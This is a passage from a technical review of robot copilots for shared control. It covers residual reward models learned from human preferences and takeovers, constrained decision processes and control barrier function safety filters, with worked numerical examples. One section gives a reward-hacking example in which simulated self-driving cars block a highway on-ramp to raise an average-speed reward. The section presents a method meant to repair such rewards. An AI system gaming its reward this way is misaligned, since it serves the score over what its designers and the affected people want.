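Seventeen people played Lunar Lander, each with ten trials alone and ten with the copilot, without being told which trials had assistance. They landed successfully in 3 of 170 trials alone and 55 of 170 with the copilot, a large improvement (p < 0.001). However, 61% of the assisted flights ended in a crash or out of bounds, compared with 10% for the slow-reacting simulated pilot, so real people were evidently much harder to help. In another version of the game, where the lander has to reach a point in the air, the copilot raised success from 17% to 35%. People also used a real robot arm to place a disc on one of two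 posts. They succeeded in 89% of trials alone. With the copilot, they succeeded in every trial and took about a third fewer steps.

Because this copilot alters every command, it can make good ones worse. In the block-pushing task, an expert pilot's success fell from 99% to 95% with assistance. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) deals with this by adding a function that decides at each step whether to execute the pilot's action or the diffusion copilot's. In training, an expert first learns from rewards, then the copilot learns from the expert's recordings with the goal removed, and finally the designers define this function. The paper proves a lower bound on the expected return that depends on how well the pilot and the copilot each perform. In the cursor task used to test BRACE, people did only slightly better with IDA than with the 2018 method.

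### A simulated user built from five minutes of steering

Some copilots depend on an expert, but Sha and colleagues point out that if a program can already do the task well by itself, a person steering the robot is often no longer the bottleneck. Their 2026 copilot needs no expert and, like some earlier copilots, is trained on rewards.

The copilot adds a correction to each command:

executed action = command + k × correction

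The factor k limits the size of the copilot's corrections, and the reward includes a small penalty for making one. The copilot has no tolerance threshold and never chooses between the user's action and its own. A user who moves towards a bolt keeps moving towards it while the copilot straightens the grip.

Sha and colleagues trained the copilot with a simulated pilot that reuses a few minutes of recorded human commands. The simulated pilot finds the recorded commands closest to the gripper's current position, angle and opening, picks one at random with a preference for the nearest, and replays the next 5 to 15 commands. Replaying several commands keeps it from switching between recordings at every step. The researchers also added bursts of random movement because the copilot can push the arm into positions that aren't in the recordings.

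Sixteen students then worked with a real arm. Twelve beginners meshed gears and inserted pegs, and four experienced operators threaded nuts. Success rates rose in all three tasks, by up to 30% in nut threading, and people generally finished faster. In the peg task, the copilot held the gripper steady above the peg and let the user decide when to grasp. Participants also reported a lower workload and more satisfaction, but these ratings are weaker evidence than those of Yoneda and colleagues' participants, because Sha and colleagues told people which method they were using and described beforehand how the copilot would correct their errors.

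The simulations paired the copilot with five kinds of pilot. The scores, taken over 1,000 trials, measure progress towards the finished state on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Simulated pilot | Nut threading alone | Nut threading with copilot | Peg insertion alone | Peg insertion with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from recordings (used in training) | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Network imitating people | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
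| Noisy expert | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Slow-reacting expert | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Expert | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The copilot helped every pilot on the nut task, including four it had not trained with, but it made the two most skilled pilots slightly worse on the peg task. The peg scores overstate performance because the scale runs over 15 centimetres. A peg that stops 1.5 centimetres short scores 0.9, even though the task's clearance is under a millimetre.

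The choice of training pilot mattered far more here than it had in 2018. A copilot trained with the network that imitates people scored 0.02 or less in nut threading with every pilot, including the one it had trained with. Sha and colleagues think it settled early on behaviour that earned the general rewards and never found the success reward. If they are right, a dense known term can slow learning as well as speed it up, since the copilot may stop exploring once it earns the general rewards. This result still does not test the split, because the same reward worked well with a better simulated pilot.

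They also tested diffusion copilots, though not with Yoneda and colleagues' exact method. One trained on expert recordings scored 0.61 when threading nuts by itself, but no more than 0.34 when it had to follow any of the five pilots. With the expert pilot, it scored 0.28, less than half of what that pilot scored alone. Pulling each action partly towards the user's command seems to work badly in a task that needs one precise, sustained rotation.

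The assisted sessions also produced better training data for robots that work alone. Sha and colleagues trained two programs to mesh gears from camera images, using equal numbers of successful recordings. The program trained on assisted recordings inserted the gear in 9 of 20 attempts, and the one trained on unassisted recordings never did.

The simulated pilot imitates people who steered without help, and Sha and colleagues acknowledge that people may steer differently with help. The researchers encouraged this by asking participants to concentrate on coarse movements and telling them that the copilot would complete an insertion once the part was close. A participant who followed these instructions would have stopped making the fine adjustments that the simulated pilot had learned to imitate.

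## Fitting an explicit model of the missing reward

Designers can fit an explicit model of the user's part of the reward. Training a copilot on the summed reward leaves that part unmodelled. The model, called a residual reward, is a learned function that scores each step, and the program adds this score to the known reward.

A model can score outcomes that nobody has tried. After a few flights that ended facing the door, it could estimate the score for a landing turned ten degrees further, and the copilot could practise that landing in simulation without the pilot. A model also lets designers reuse feedback. If they rewrite the tilt penalty, they can refit the model to the stored judgements without new flights. They can also inspect the model, for example by plotting its score against the camera's heading to see whether the score peaks when the camera faces the door.

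Most of the methods in this section train robots that then act alone, and none of the experiments tested a copilot, so the claim that these methods would work in shared control is an inference.

### From choices between clips to a reward

Many of these methods learn from people's choices between two clips of the robot, so the program needs a rule that connects rankings to numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If R₁ and R₂ are the total modelled rewards of the two clips, the probability that the person picks clip 1 is

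P(clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Two clips with equal totals each have a 50% chance of being picked. A clip that is 1 point better has a 73% chance, and one that is 3 points better has a 95% chance. The program fits the reward model by minimising the sum of −log P over all the choices people made, which makes those choices more probable under the model. If the model gives clip 1 a 73% chance, the loss is 0.31 when the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 when they pick clip 2. In the second case, the program shifts reward from the steps in clip 1 towards those in clip 2.

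Learning a whole reward this way takes thousands of comparisons. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, reduce that number by starting from a reward that already exists:

r̂(s, a) = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a, r⁰(s, a))

The prior reward, r⁰, is whatever reward function the designers have before training, so it takes the place of the known term. The residual, r′, is a small neural network that receives the situation, the action and the prior's score. Cao and colleagues derive the sum of the two from Bayes' rule, starting from a belief about the true reward that is centred on r⁰, which makes large corrections less probable than small ones. In theory this leads to a penalty on the square of the residual, but in practice they use a function that keeps each of the residual's outputs between −1 and 1.

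The robot practises, and at fixed intervals a teacher compares pairs of 50-step clips from that practice. The program updates the residual and then recomputes the reward of every stored step. One choice can therefore change the rewards of thousands of steps recorded earlier, whereas a button press in the 2018 drone study scored one flight.

### Removing each part of the sum

Cao and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each. In four, a robot arm pressed a button, swept a puck into a hole, opened a door or unlocked one. In two others, a two-legged robot and a four-legged robot learned to walk. The last two repeated the button and puck tasks with camera images in place of exact positions. The teacher was a script that compared clips using the true reward, which the learner had no access to.

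They tried three kinds of prior: a simple formula, such as the negative distance from hand to object and from object to goal; a reward function that GPT-5 wrote from the task's source code; and a reward learned from demonstrations. With each, the residual method did better overall than PEBBLE, an earlier method that learns the entire reward from preferences.

On the button task, learning a residual on top of a demonstration reward reached 100% success, while fine-tuning the reward network itself on preferences stalled at 20%. Cao and colleagues traced the failure to the switch between training objectives. As soon as the objective changed, the gradient fell to almost zero, so each update barely moved the network. The residual method avoids the switch because it keeps the demonstration reward frozen.

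They also trained robots with each part of the sum removed, a test missing from the 2018 paper. On the button and door-unlocking tasks, robots that learned from the prior alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, compared with 100% for the full sum. In the camera tasks, the prior alone led to almost no successes, because its formula couldn't include the object's current position, which is needed to describe the goal. With the prior set to zero, learning started more slowly than with PEBBLE, which begins with a period of unsupervised exploration that Cao and colleagues had left out. Both parts therefore contributed, which supports splitting the reward, although these robots had no pilot and their feedback came from a script.

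A more detailed prior isn't always better. GPT-5's prior worked best in most of the arm tasks, but in the walking tasks learning was slower with it than with a simple penalty for leaning. For the two-legged walker, this penalty ranged from 0 when the torso was upright to −1 when it was upside down. It kept the robot standing, but the robot had to learn everything about moving forward from preferences. GPT-5's prior rewarded speed, posture and height, which are the right quantities. But a walker that stood still at the right height could already earn half of the maximum reward, and one that walked faster than 1 metre per second lost points for no reason. The residual had to cancel part of this reward before the robot could learn to walk.

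### Fewer comparisons, mistakes and real people

The standard training budget for the button task was 5,000 comparisons, which would take a person about seven hours at five seconds each. When Cao and colleagues cut each batch from 50 comparisons to 5, PEBBLE's success fell below 60%, while the residual method stayed at 85% or above with the formula or GPT-5's reward as its prior. The residual method did worse with the reward from demonstrations, which gives little guidance in situations the demonstrators never visited.

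They also made the teacher unreliable in two ways. One version chose at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so it erred mostly when the two options were nearly equal. The other gave the wrong answer in a fixed share of comparisons, including easy ones. The table gives success rates on the button task.

| Prior | Errs on close calls | 10% wrong answers | 15% wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
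| None (preferences only) | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Simple formula | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| Written by GPT-5 | 94.9% | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Learned from demonstrations | 86.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |

The results in the close-call column come from a different base algorithm and fewer training steps than those in the other two columns, so they aren't directly comparable. With a good prior, having 10% of answers wrong did almost no harm, but at 15% even the best version failed about half the time. In Gao and colleagues' study, people who deleted mistyped words gave a misleading signal less than 2% of the time. Comparing two similar clips of a moving arm is harder, so error rates above 10% are plausible.

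Five volunteers then replaced the script on a window-opening task. They made 400 comparisons in total for each training run, and over five seeds the residual method learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE. However, the screen showed each clip's total reward for volunteers to consult when unsure, and no such number would exist for a goal that only the user knows. In some comparisons, most volunteers still preferred the lower-scoring clip because the other looked clumsy.

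Cao and colleagues also moved policies from simulation to a real arm. After 600,000 training steps, the residual method picked up a cube and carried it to a target in 85% of trials, while PEBBLE never did. On pushing, the gap between the two methods narrowed from 20 percentage points after 600,000 steps to 5 after 800,000. The training comparisons again came from the true reward instead of from people, so these results show that the policies transfer to a real arm but don't show whether people can teach them.

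### When feedback can overturn the prior

The limit on the residual determines how far feedback can override the designers' prior. Suppose a robot has a single step to choose between actions A and B, and the prior scores A at 1 and B at 0. If people consistently prefer B, the residual can move to −0.9 for A and +0.9 for B. The totals are then 0.1 and 0.9, and the robot chooses B. If the prior instead scores A at 3, the same residual gives totals of 2.1 and 0.9, and the robot still chooses A. Because each residual output stays between −1 and 1, feedback can overcome a gap in the prior only if it is less than 2 points.

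Cao and colleagues illustrate their method with a car that loses 1 point for touching an obstacle and gains 10 for reaching its destination. With those numbers, feedback could not cancel the reward for arriving, but it could cancel nearly all of the obstacle penalty, the only safety term in the example, and could even make an obstacle score higher than open ground.

A larger penalty would outweigh the residual in a single step, but the residual could still outweigh the penalty over a whole flight, because the residual is limited only per step and the robot maximises the total. Suppose a drone can take a 20-step route that passes close to someone's head for one step, with a penalty of 3, and the pilot likes the view. If the residual settles at +0.5 per step on that route and 0 on a safer one, the risky route totals 10 − 3 = 7 and the safer route totals 0. When two 50-step clips are compared,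 the residual can shift the difference between their totals by almost 100 points.

The paper treats the prior as a best guess for feedback to correct, so none of this is a flaw by its standards. Cao and colleagues even scale down priors that vary much more than the residual, so that feedback can still correct them. To test robustness, they reversed the sign of the prior so that it rewarded the arm for moving away from the button. The arm still reached 100% success, because the residual network learned that people preferred clips with low prior scores. Feedback also overrode the reversed prior on the door-unlocking task, though learning was slower than with PEBBLE. A designer who wrote the prior as a safety rule would consider this a failure, because a user who consistently preferred risky clips could reverse the rule.

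### Repairing only what the prior gets wrong

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) also adds a learned correction to a written reward, but discourages changes where that reward already works. Reward hacking means earning a high score through behaviour the designers didn't want. In one of the paper's tasks, the written reward is the average speed of traffic on a highway, and self-driving cars raise it by blocking the on-ramp so nobody can merge.

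The method treats a comparison differently depending on whether the written reward ranks the two drives in the same order as the person. If it does, the training loss penalises any correction to either drive's score. If it doesn't, the loss penalises corrections to the score of the drive the person preferred, so the program mostly lowers the score of the other one. In the traffic example, blocking the ramp loses points, while letting cars merge keeps roughly the same score. These penalties fade over successive rounds, so corrections can still raise the score where the written reward was too low.

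The method also pairs behaviour from the current policy with behaviour from a reference policy, such as one trained on a few human drives, so that people compare suspicious behaviour with something more ordinary. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested it on traffic control, insulin dosing, pandemic lockdowns and a small grid world, using three seeds and simulated preferences. By the end, the method matched or beat every alternative, including Cao and colleagues' residual method, which picks its pairs from the current policy's own behaviour.

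This seems to conflict with the residual method's success against a reversed prior. A likely explanation is that a reversed prior is wrong everywhere, so almost any comparison exposes it, but an error confined to the on-ramp shows up only when someone sees a drive that leaves the ramp open.

In shared control, the user's own unassisted flights could serve as the reference. Participants in the 2018 studies flew such trials anyway, and even a poor pilot's flights might be good enough, because the method worked with a randomly initialised reference policy. But the method would not protect a safety term. If a user prefers a fast landing to a safe one, it treats the safe landing's higher score as an error and lowers it.

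### A residual inferred from takeovers

Sometimes the designers have a working policy but no formula for the reward behind it, for instance because the policy learned from demonstrations. *MEREQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses the policy itself in place of that reward. A person watches the robot, takes over when it does something they dislike and returns control when they are satisfied. The method infers from these takeovers how the person's reward differs from the one the policy already follows.

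It builds on a technique from Li, Tang and colleagues, in *Residual Q-Learning*, which assumes that the old policy has the same maximum-entropy form as the user model described earlier:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / τ)

Here τ is a temperature that sets how random the choices are. The formula lets the program calculate differences in action value from the policy's probabilities. Suppose a car in the middle lane moves left with probability 0.6, stays with probability 0.2 and moves right with probability 0.2. At τ = 1, the value of moving left must exceed that of moving right by log(0.6 / 0.2), or about 1.1 points. This calculation doesn't require any information about whether the old reward favoured speed, comfort or something else.

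It then needs to learn only the additional value that the residual reward r_R creates. The residual action value, Q_R, is the new action value minus the old one, and the program updates it with

Q_R(s, a) ← r_R(s, a) + γ · E[τ′ · log Σ exp((Q_R(s′, a′) + τ · log π(a′ | s′)) / τ′)]

The sum runs over the possible next actions a′, E averages over the next situations s′, and τ′ is the new policy's temperature. In words, the value of an action is its residual reward now plus the discounted value of choosing well at the next step. The term log π brings in what the old policy knew, so the old reward itself never appears. The new policy combines the two in the same way:

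π′(a | s) ∝ exp((Q_R(s, a) + τ · log π(a | s)) / τ′)

Suppose the person prefers the right-hand lane, and moving right has a residual action value of 2 while the other actions have 0. With both temperatures at 1, the program multiplies the old probability of moving right by e², or about 7.4, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The car now moves right 65% of the time, moves left 26% and stays 9%. If a lorry had been in the right lane, the old policy might have moved right only 0.1% of the time, and the same residual would raise that to less than 1%. The new policy therefore still avoids a dangerous action as long as the old policy's aversion to it was strong compared with the new preference.

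Li and colleagues assume that someone writes the residual reward. MEReQ infers it as a weighted sum of features, such as how far to the right the car is driving. Its gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights θ_R, is

∇L = Σₖ f_R(ξₖ) − Σₖ E[f_R(ξ)]

The first part adds up the features during the person's takeovers, ξₖ. The second adds up the features the current policy would be expected to produce over the same number of steps. If the person drives 10 steps in the right lane, the lane feature totals 10. If the current policy's expected total is 4, the difference is 6, and the program raises the weight on that lane. As the policy improves, the difference shrinks and the weight settles.

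Estimating the second part requires a simulator, and the person has to wait between rounds while the program trains. MEReQ gets some extra data without further input from the person by treating the robot's behaviour during most of the time before a takeover as good enough to the person.

### How well takeovers worked

Chen, Tang and colleagues tested MEReQ on two simulated tasks with eight seeds, using a program as the expert. In the highway driving task, the expert was programmed to prefer the rightmost lane. In the other task, an arm pushed a wine bottle to a goal, and the expert was programmed to prefer pushing near the base so the bottle wouldn't tip over. They counted the steps the expert controlled before its takeovers fell to 5% of the time. On the highway, MEReQ needed 2,252 expert steps on average, while a version of maximum-entropy inference that fine-tuned the old policy but inferred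 the whole reward needed 4,330. For the bottle, the averages were 2,342 and 2,976, with overlapping confidence intervals.

In the bottle task, they also scored the finished policies using the expert's own reward. The expert averaged −115.9, MEReQ −140.5 and fine-tuned maximum-entropy inference −214.1. HG-DAgger, which only imitates the expert's takeovers, averaged −157.5. That is 17 points below MEReQ, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of either method's rewards. MEReQ therefore showed a much clearer advantage over inferring the reward from scratch than over not inferring one at all.

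The researchers ran three trials per method with a human expert. On the highway task, the expert controlled 654 steps with MEReQ and 1,270 with fine-tuned maximum-entropy inference. With a real arm and bottle, the expert controlled 423 and 564 steps, respectively. These trials did not include HG-DAgger, the closest competitor in simulation. The researchers also told the expert what to prefer, and MEReQ already had a feature for that preference. A real user might take over for a reason no feature describes, and the program would then have to attribute the takeover to whichever listed feature happened to change.

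Leaving collisions out of the residual's features gives the safety terms some protection, because takeovers then can't change the collision penalty. However, the rewards learned for other features can still outweigh that penalty. In the highway task, a collision loses 0.5 points and each step in the rightmost lane earns 0.5, so under the expert's own reward, a single step in that lane would offset a collision.

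*Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) gives designers more control over this balance by putting a weight ω on the old reward, so that the new policy maximises ωr + r_R. In the lane example, with the same residual values, ω = 2 would square the old probabilities before combining them, and the car would again move left more often than right. With *Residual-MPPI* (2024), the robot can use an added reward immediately by planning a few steps ahead from the old policy's suggestions. On three simulated robots, the method used 2,000 steps of data for its dynamics model and earned total rewards comparable to those of a residual method trained for 4 million steps. Both methods need someone to supply the residual reward, but they could use one that a program had inferred.

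### Adding reasons to choices

One of the newest methods comes closest to the 2018 sum. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, train a simulated off-road robot on

r_total = r_env + λ_H · r_H

The task reward, r_env, gives credit for reaching the goal and penalises collisions, passing close to obstacles and jerky control. The human reward, r_H, comes from 350 comparisons in which people also ticked reasons for their choice, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness. Its weight, λ_H, is 0.1 or 0.2, so the human reward counts for much less than the task reward at each step.

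The reward model has two outputs that share a layer. One scores each step, and the other predicts which reasons the person ticked. Learning to predict "safe clearance" trains the shared layer to represent distance from obstacles, which the scoring output can then use. Comparisons don't fully determine the reward of each step, so Nayak and colleagues add a regularisation term that penalises large scores and abrupt changes between steps.

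At λ_H = 0.2, adding the human reward raised success from 67.5% to 77.5%. A comparison of training objectives makes it less clear that the reasons caused the improvement.

| Human reward trained on | Success at λ_H = 0.1 | Success at λ_H = 0.2 | Annotators' preference at λ_H = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices, regularised | 75.0% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
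| Choices and reasons, regularised | 78.3% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

The last column shows how often three annotators, who didn't know which policy was which, preferred each policy's paths. A human reward trained on choices alone did no better than the task reward, and adding reasons improved it. But regularisation improved it by at least as much without requiring more information from anyone, and at λ_H = 0.2, using reasons as well as regularisation lowered the success rate. When the user is also steering, it would make sense to try regularisation first.

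The predicted reasons might still help designers inspect the model. If the second output predicts "smoothness" for a path that scrapes past a rock, something is wrong. However, that output predicts which box a person would tick, and the score comes from a separate output, so a path can score well because it is short even when the predicted reason is safe clearance.

### Corrections as hints, not targets

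MEReQ assumes that what people do during a takeover shows fairly well what they want. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that corrections show when and roughly how to adjust better than they show the adjustment itself. The residual in this study is an action, not a reward. A person adds corrections to the commands of a humanoid robot that stacks trays, inserts a marker into a groove and stacks cups, whereas in Sha and colleagues' copilot, a program adds corrections to a person's commands.

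In 8 to 10 attempts per task, a person nudged the arm whenever it was about to fail. The program used the five moments before each correction to learn when the robot needs help. It used the corrections to find the two or three combinations of movements of the arm's seven joints that people relied on. The robot then tried such adjustments by itself and learned from a task reward which ones worked.

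| Successes out of 12 | Trays | Marker | Cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Directly imitating the corrections | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Learning adjustments from the task reward | 12 | 7 | 8 |

Imitation made tray stacking worse than leaving the robot alone. A person's nudge suits the exact position in which they made it, so a copy applied a moment later or a centimetre away can knock the tray out of line. The imitating program could also move all seven joints, whereas the program that learned from reward could use only two or three combinations of movements. Singh and colleagues trained a second imitator with the same restriction and found that its adjustments were typically almost four times as large as the reward-trained program's. They did not report how often it succeeded, so the restriction may account for some of the difference in stacking performance.

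Which moments a detector is trained on matters for any system that learns from takeovers. A detector trained on moments during corrections never activated in ten unassisted attempts, because during a correction the person had already moved the arm somewhere the robot would not have gone alone. A detector trained on the moments just before corrections activated in all ten, although on the marker task it caught only 17 of 36 corrections in recordings held back for testing.

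This method needs a task reward to evaluate its attempts. If only the pilot knows the goal, designers would have to ask the pilot for that reward or fit a model of it.

### What a copilot would need from these methods

The methods differ in what they take as given and what they ask of people.

| Method | Known in advance | What the person supplies | What the program infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Formula for part of the reward | A score for each flight | Values of actions |
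| Cao and colleagues | A prior reward that may be wrong | Choices between short clips | A limited residual reward for each step |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | A written reward and a reference policy | Choices between whole attempts | A correction, mostly downwards |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | An old policy, a list of features and a simulator | Takeovers | Weights on the features |
| Nayak and colleagues | A task reward | Choices and reasons | A human reward for each step |
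| Singh and colleagues | An old policy and a task reward | Small corrections | When and how to adjust an action |

In shared control, a copilot pretrained on the known reward term could serve as the old policy for MEReQ, but the pilot steers constantly, so it would be unclear when a takeover begins.

A private goal is also harder to model because it can change from one use to the next. A driver who likes the right-hand lane will probably like it tomorrow, so one fitted reward can be used for many drives. But the drone's pilot may want a different object on each flight, so the reward model, like the copilot, has to take the pilot's commands as input.

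Both paths in a comparison must also have the same goal. Nayak and colleagues show people two paths with the same start, destination and obstacles, and a copilot's designers would also have to match the pilot's intention. A pilot in the 2018 drone study made 20 flights with the copilot, which form 190 possible pairs. If the four objects came up equally often, the pilot would have wanted the same object in both flights in only 40 of those pairs.

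## Turning safety terms into constraints and filters

A learned residual or an ordinary reward for success can outweigh a safety penalty. A copilot that maximises the sum of these terms will accept some collisions if it gains enough elsewhere. In an invented example, a drone succeeds 60% of the time and never collides on a safe route, but succeeds 85% of the time and collides 10% of the time on a risky one. If a success earns 100 points and a collision loses 100, the safe route is worth 60 points on average and the risky route 85 − 10 = 75, so the copilot takes the risky route.

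The risky route scores higher until the penalty exceeds 250 points, because it earns 25 more points per flight and has a collision only once in ten flights. This threshold depends on the other values. If a success earns 200 points instead of 100, the penalty has to exceed 500. If a success still earns 100 points but the safe route works only half the time, the penalty has to exceed 350. Designers may not know these success rates in advance, and the points for success may come from the user.

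An enormous crash penalty can keep the drone from flying at all. Suppose success earns 100 points, a crash loses 100,000, and the best available route succeeds 90% of the time and crashes once in a thousand flights. That route's expected score is 90 − 100 = −10, so the drone does better by staying on the ground. Under the 2018 tolerance rule, a large crash penalty can also make the copilot correct the pilot less.

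### Limits in place of penalties

A constraint is a limit that the policy must respect whatever it could gain by exceeding it. In a constrained Markov decision process, each step has a cost, c, as well as a reward, and the program has to solve

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

E is the average over possible flights, and d is the limit. If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the flight, nothing else has a cost, and there is no discounting, the expected cost is the probability of a collision. Setting d = 0.01 rules out always taking the risky route, however many points a success earns.

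The policy may still take the risky route on one flight in ten. Overall, it then collides on 1% of flights and succeeds on 62.5%, up from 60%, so this mixture is the best policy under the limit. On flights that take the risky route, the people near the drone face a 10% risk of a collision.

A program can find this mixture by adjusting the collision penalty, λ, which is a Lagrange multiplier. It raises λ while the collision rate is above the limit and lowers λ while the rate is below it. In the example, λ settles at 250, where the two routes have equal value. If the reward for success doubles, λ settles at 500 and the limit stays at 1%. Designers therefore only have to decide what collision rate is acceptable.

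The average also covers different starting situations, so some of them may remain unsafe, as *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) warns. If pilots choose the drone's four target objects equally often, a policy could meet a 1% collision limit while colliding on 4% of flights to film the door and on none of the others.

A chance constraint limits the probability that a flight goes badly. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) gives each kind of harm a safety budget and an allowed probability of exceeding it. Suppose a drone incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends within a metre of a person. An average limit of 5 would allow nine flights with no such steps and a tenth with 50. A chance constraint with a budget of 5 and an allowed probability of 1% would rule that out, because 10% of flights exceed the budget. It would allow the drone to take the risky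 route one time in ten, since the chance of a collision on any flight is still 1%.

Chance constraints are harder to compute with because they depend on the whole flight, not only the present state. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) shows that a program can still treat the problem as a constrained decision process if the state includes some information from earlier steps.

### Constraining the known term and dropping the feedback

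Schaff and Walter trained their copilot, which needs no user feedback, under a constraint of this kind. The robot executes aₕ + aᵣ, the user's command plus the copilot's correction, and training looks for the copilot policy, πᵣ, that solves

minimise E[‖aᵣ‖] subject to J(πᵣ) ≥ d

Here ‖aᵣ‖ is the size of the correction, and J is the expected discounted return from R_general when the user and the copilot fly together. The threshold d is now a minimum return instead of a maximum cost. The Lagrangian combines the two parts into one expression, which the program minimises over πᵣ and maximises over λ ≥ 0:

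E[‖aᵣ‖] + λ · (d − J(πᵣ))

Suppose the threshold is −20 and the pair's current return is −50. The bracket equals 30, so λ rises and the return counts for more in training. Once the return rises above −20, the bracket turns negative, λ falls, and the copilot can make smaller corrections.

During training, a simulated pilot gives a command at each step and the copilot samples a correction. The simulator executes the sum of the command and the correction, then returns the next state and the known reward. After a batch of steps, the program updates the copilot's network with PPO, weighting the size of the corrections by 1/(1 + λ) and the return by λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 9, for example, the return counts for 90%. The program then adjusts λ and collects another batch. Schaff and Walter trained for 100 million steps. For the first 100,000 steps, the copilot made no corrections while the network learned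 what return the pilot earned alone.

This design avoids both feedback after every trial and retraining for each task. It can also handle continuous actions, such as any amount of thrust. Schaff and Walter's third criticism of the 2018 copilot is that it can only choose from a finite list of actions.

In the experiments, R_general penalises crashing and leaving the area, with extra terms that favour slow, level flight. In Lunar Lander it also penalises fuel use. The crash penalty is therefore in the known term, whereas in 2018 it was in the feedback term. The general form of the method allows a separate limit for each kind of harm, but Schaff and Walter set one threshold on the total return, so less tilting can still make up for more crashes.

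### What the constraint achieved

Schaff and Walter built their main simulated pilots by training networks to imitate novices, nine for Lunar Lander and 14 for a simulated quadrotor that has to reach a floating target. The table shows how a copilot trained with these imitators performed with three kinds of pilot, across 1,000 episodes each. The slow-reacting pilot repeats its last action with probability 0.8, and the noisy pilot acts at random half the time.

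| Task and pilot | Success alone | Success with copilot | Crashes alone | Crashes with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, slow-reacting | 38.9% | 62.4% | 56.7% | 29.3% |
| Lunar Lander, noisy | 19.9% | 60.2% | 79.4% | 16.1% |
| Lunar Lander, imitator | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 1.5% |
| Quadrotor, slow-reacting | 67.6% | 68.6% | 23.4% | 20.0% |
| Quadrotor, noisy | 77.2% | 86.8% | 21.2% | 0.2% |
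| Quadrotor, imitator | 1.8% | 0.3% | 90.0% | 0.1% |

The rows for the imitators show the effect of dropping the feedback term. The copilot prevented nearly all of their crashes but didn't help them reach the goal, because nothing in its training referred to a goal. A quadrotor copilot trained with the slow-reacting pilot was even worse at this. It cut that pilot's crashes from 23.4% to 0.8% but also cut its successes from 67.6% to 6.0%, so it met its safety aim mostly by holding the drone steady.

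People used the copilot's help much better than the imitators did. Sixteen participants played Lunar Lander with the copilot and with a placebo that changed nothing, without knowing which was which. With the copilot they succeeded in 90% of trials on average, and every participant did significantly better than with the placebo. Unlike the imitators, they could evidently steer a steadied lander to the flags.

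The same participants then used the same copilot in Lunar Reacher, where the goal is a random point in the air. Some points are in the top corners of the screen and require manoeuvres that were absent from the copilot's training. Every participant again succeeded significantly more often with the copilot (p ≤ 0.004). This is good evidence that a copilot without a goal can help with several tasks.

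The quadrotor results were weaker. Of 16 participants, 11 crashed significantly less often with the copilot, but only seven succeeded significantly more often. The copilot often overrode commands in order to stabilise the drone, so more trials ran out of time.

Schaff and Walter compare their 90% success rate in Lunar Lander with that of the 2018 participants, who succeeded between 30% and 80% of the time. They caution that the games differ, since theirs has continuous thrust and the 2018 version has stronger legs. One published review calls their experimental baseline weak because they compared the copilot only with no assistance. The reviewer also points out that the training simulator contains the dynamics, even though the copilot never learns a model of them, so the copilot is not guaranteed to work on a robot that moves differently.

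The threshold here also applies to an average. If nine flights each return −10 and a tenth crashes and returns −110, the average is −20, which meets a threshold of −20.

Designers could also keep both parts of the reward by maximising the user's feedback while limiting the known penalties. The copilot could then learn where users want to go without accepting collisions in exchange for approval. Schaff and Walter did not test this, and it would require the user to give feedback, which they wanted to avoid.

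### The nearest safe command

A safety filter works on single commands instead of averages. It changes a command just before execution so that the robot stays within a safe set of states. One common kind uses a control barrier function. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives an overview of the theory.

The designers choose a function h(x) that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative outside. For a drone that must stay half a metre from a wall, h could be the distance to the wall minus 0.5. The filter then allows a command u only if

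ḣ(x, u) ≥ −k · h(x)

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes when the robot executes u, and k is a positive number chosen by the designers. (The general theory allows other increasing functions of h on the right-hand side.) The filter finds the allowed command nearest to the user's by solving a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, at every step:

minimise ½‖u − u_user‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −k · h(x)

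Suppose the command sets the drone's speed towards the wall in metres per second, and k = 1. Since h falls at that speed, the condition limits the speed to h. At 2.5 metres from the wall, h is 2, so a command of 1.5 passes unchanged. At 1 metre, h is 0.5 and the filter reduces the same command to 0.5. At half a metre, the drone can't move any closer. Sideways commands always pass, because they don't change h.

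Ames and colleagues state the central theorem that if h is a valid barrier function for the robot's dynamics, a robot that starts in the safe set stays there as long as its controller varies smoothly enough and always satisfies the condition. The condition also moves the robot back toward the safe set after a small error. If a gust pushes the drone 10 centimetres past the boundary, h is −0.1, and the filter allows only commands that increase h by at least 0.1 per second.

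Ames and colleagues apply the theory to adaptive cruise control, where the driver picks a speed and the car must keep its distance from the vehicle in front. The barrier is h = D − τv, where D is the gap, v the car's speed and τ the shortest acceptable time between the two vehicles. With τ = 2 seconds, a car at 30 metres per second needs a gap of 60 metres. The driver's chosen speed is a soft aim that the program may miss, but the gap is a hard constraint, a priority that a sum of rewards cannot express.

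### What a filter needs to know

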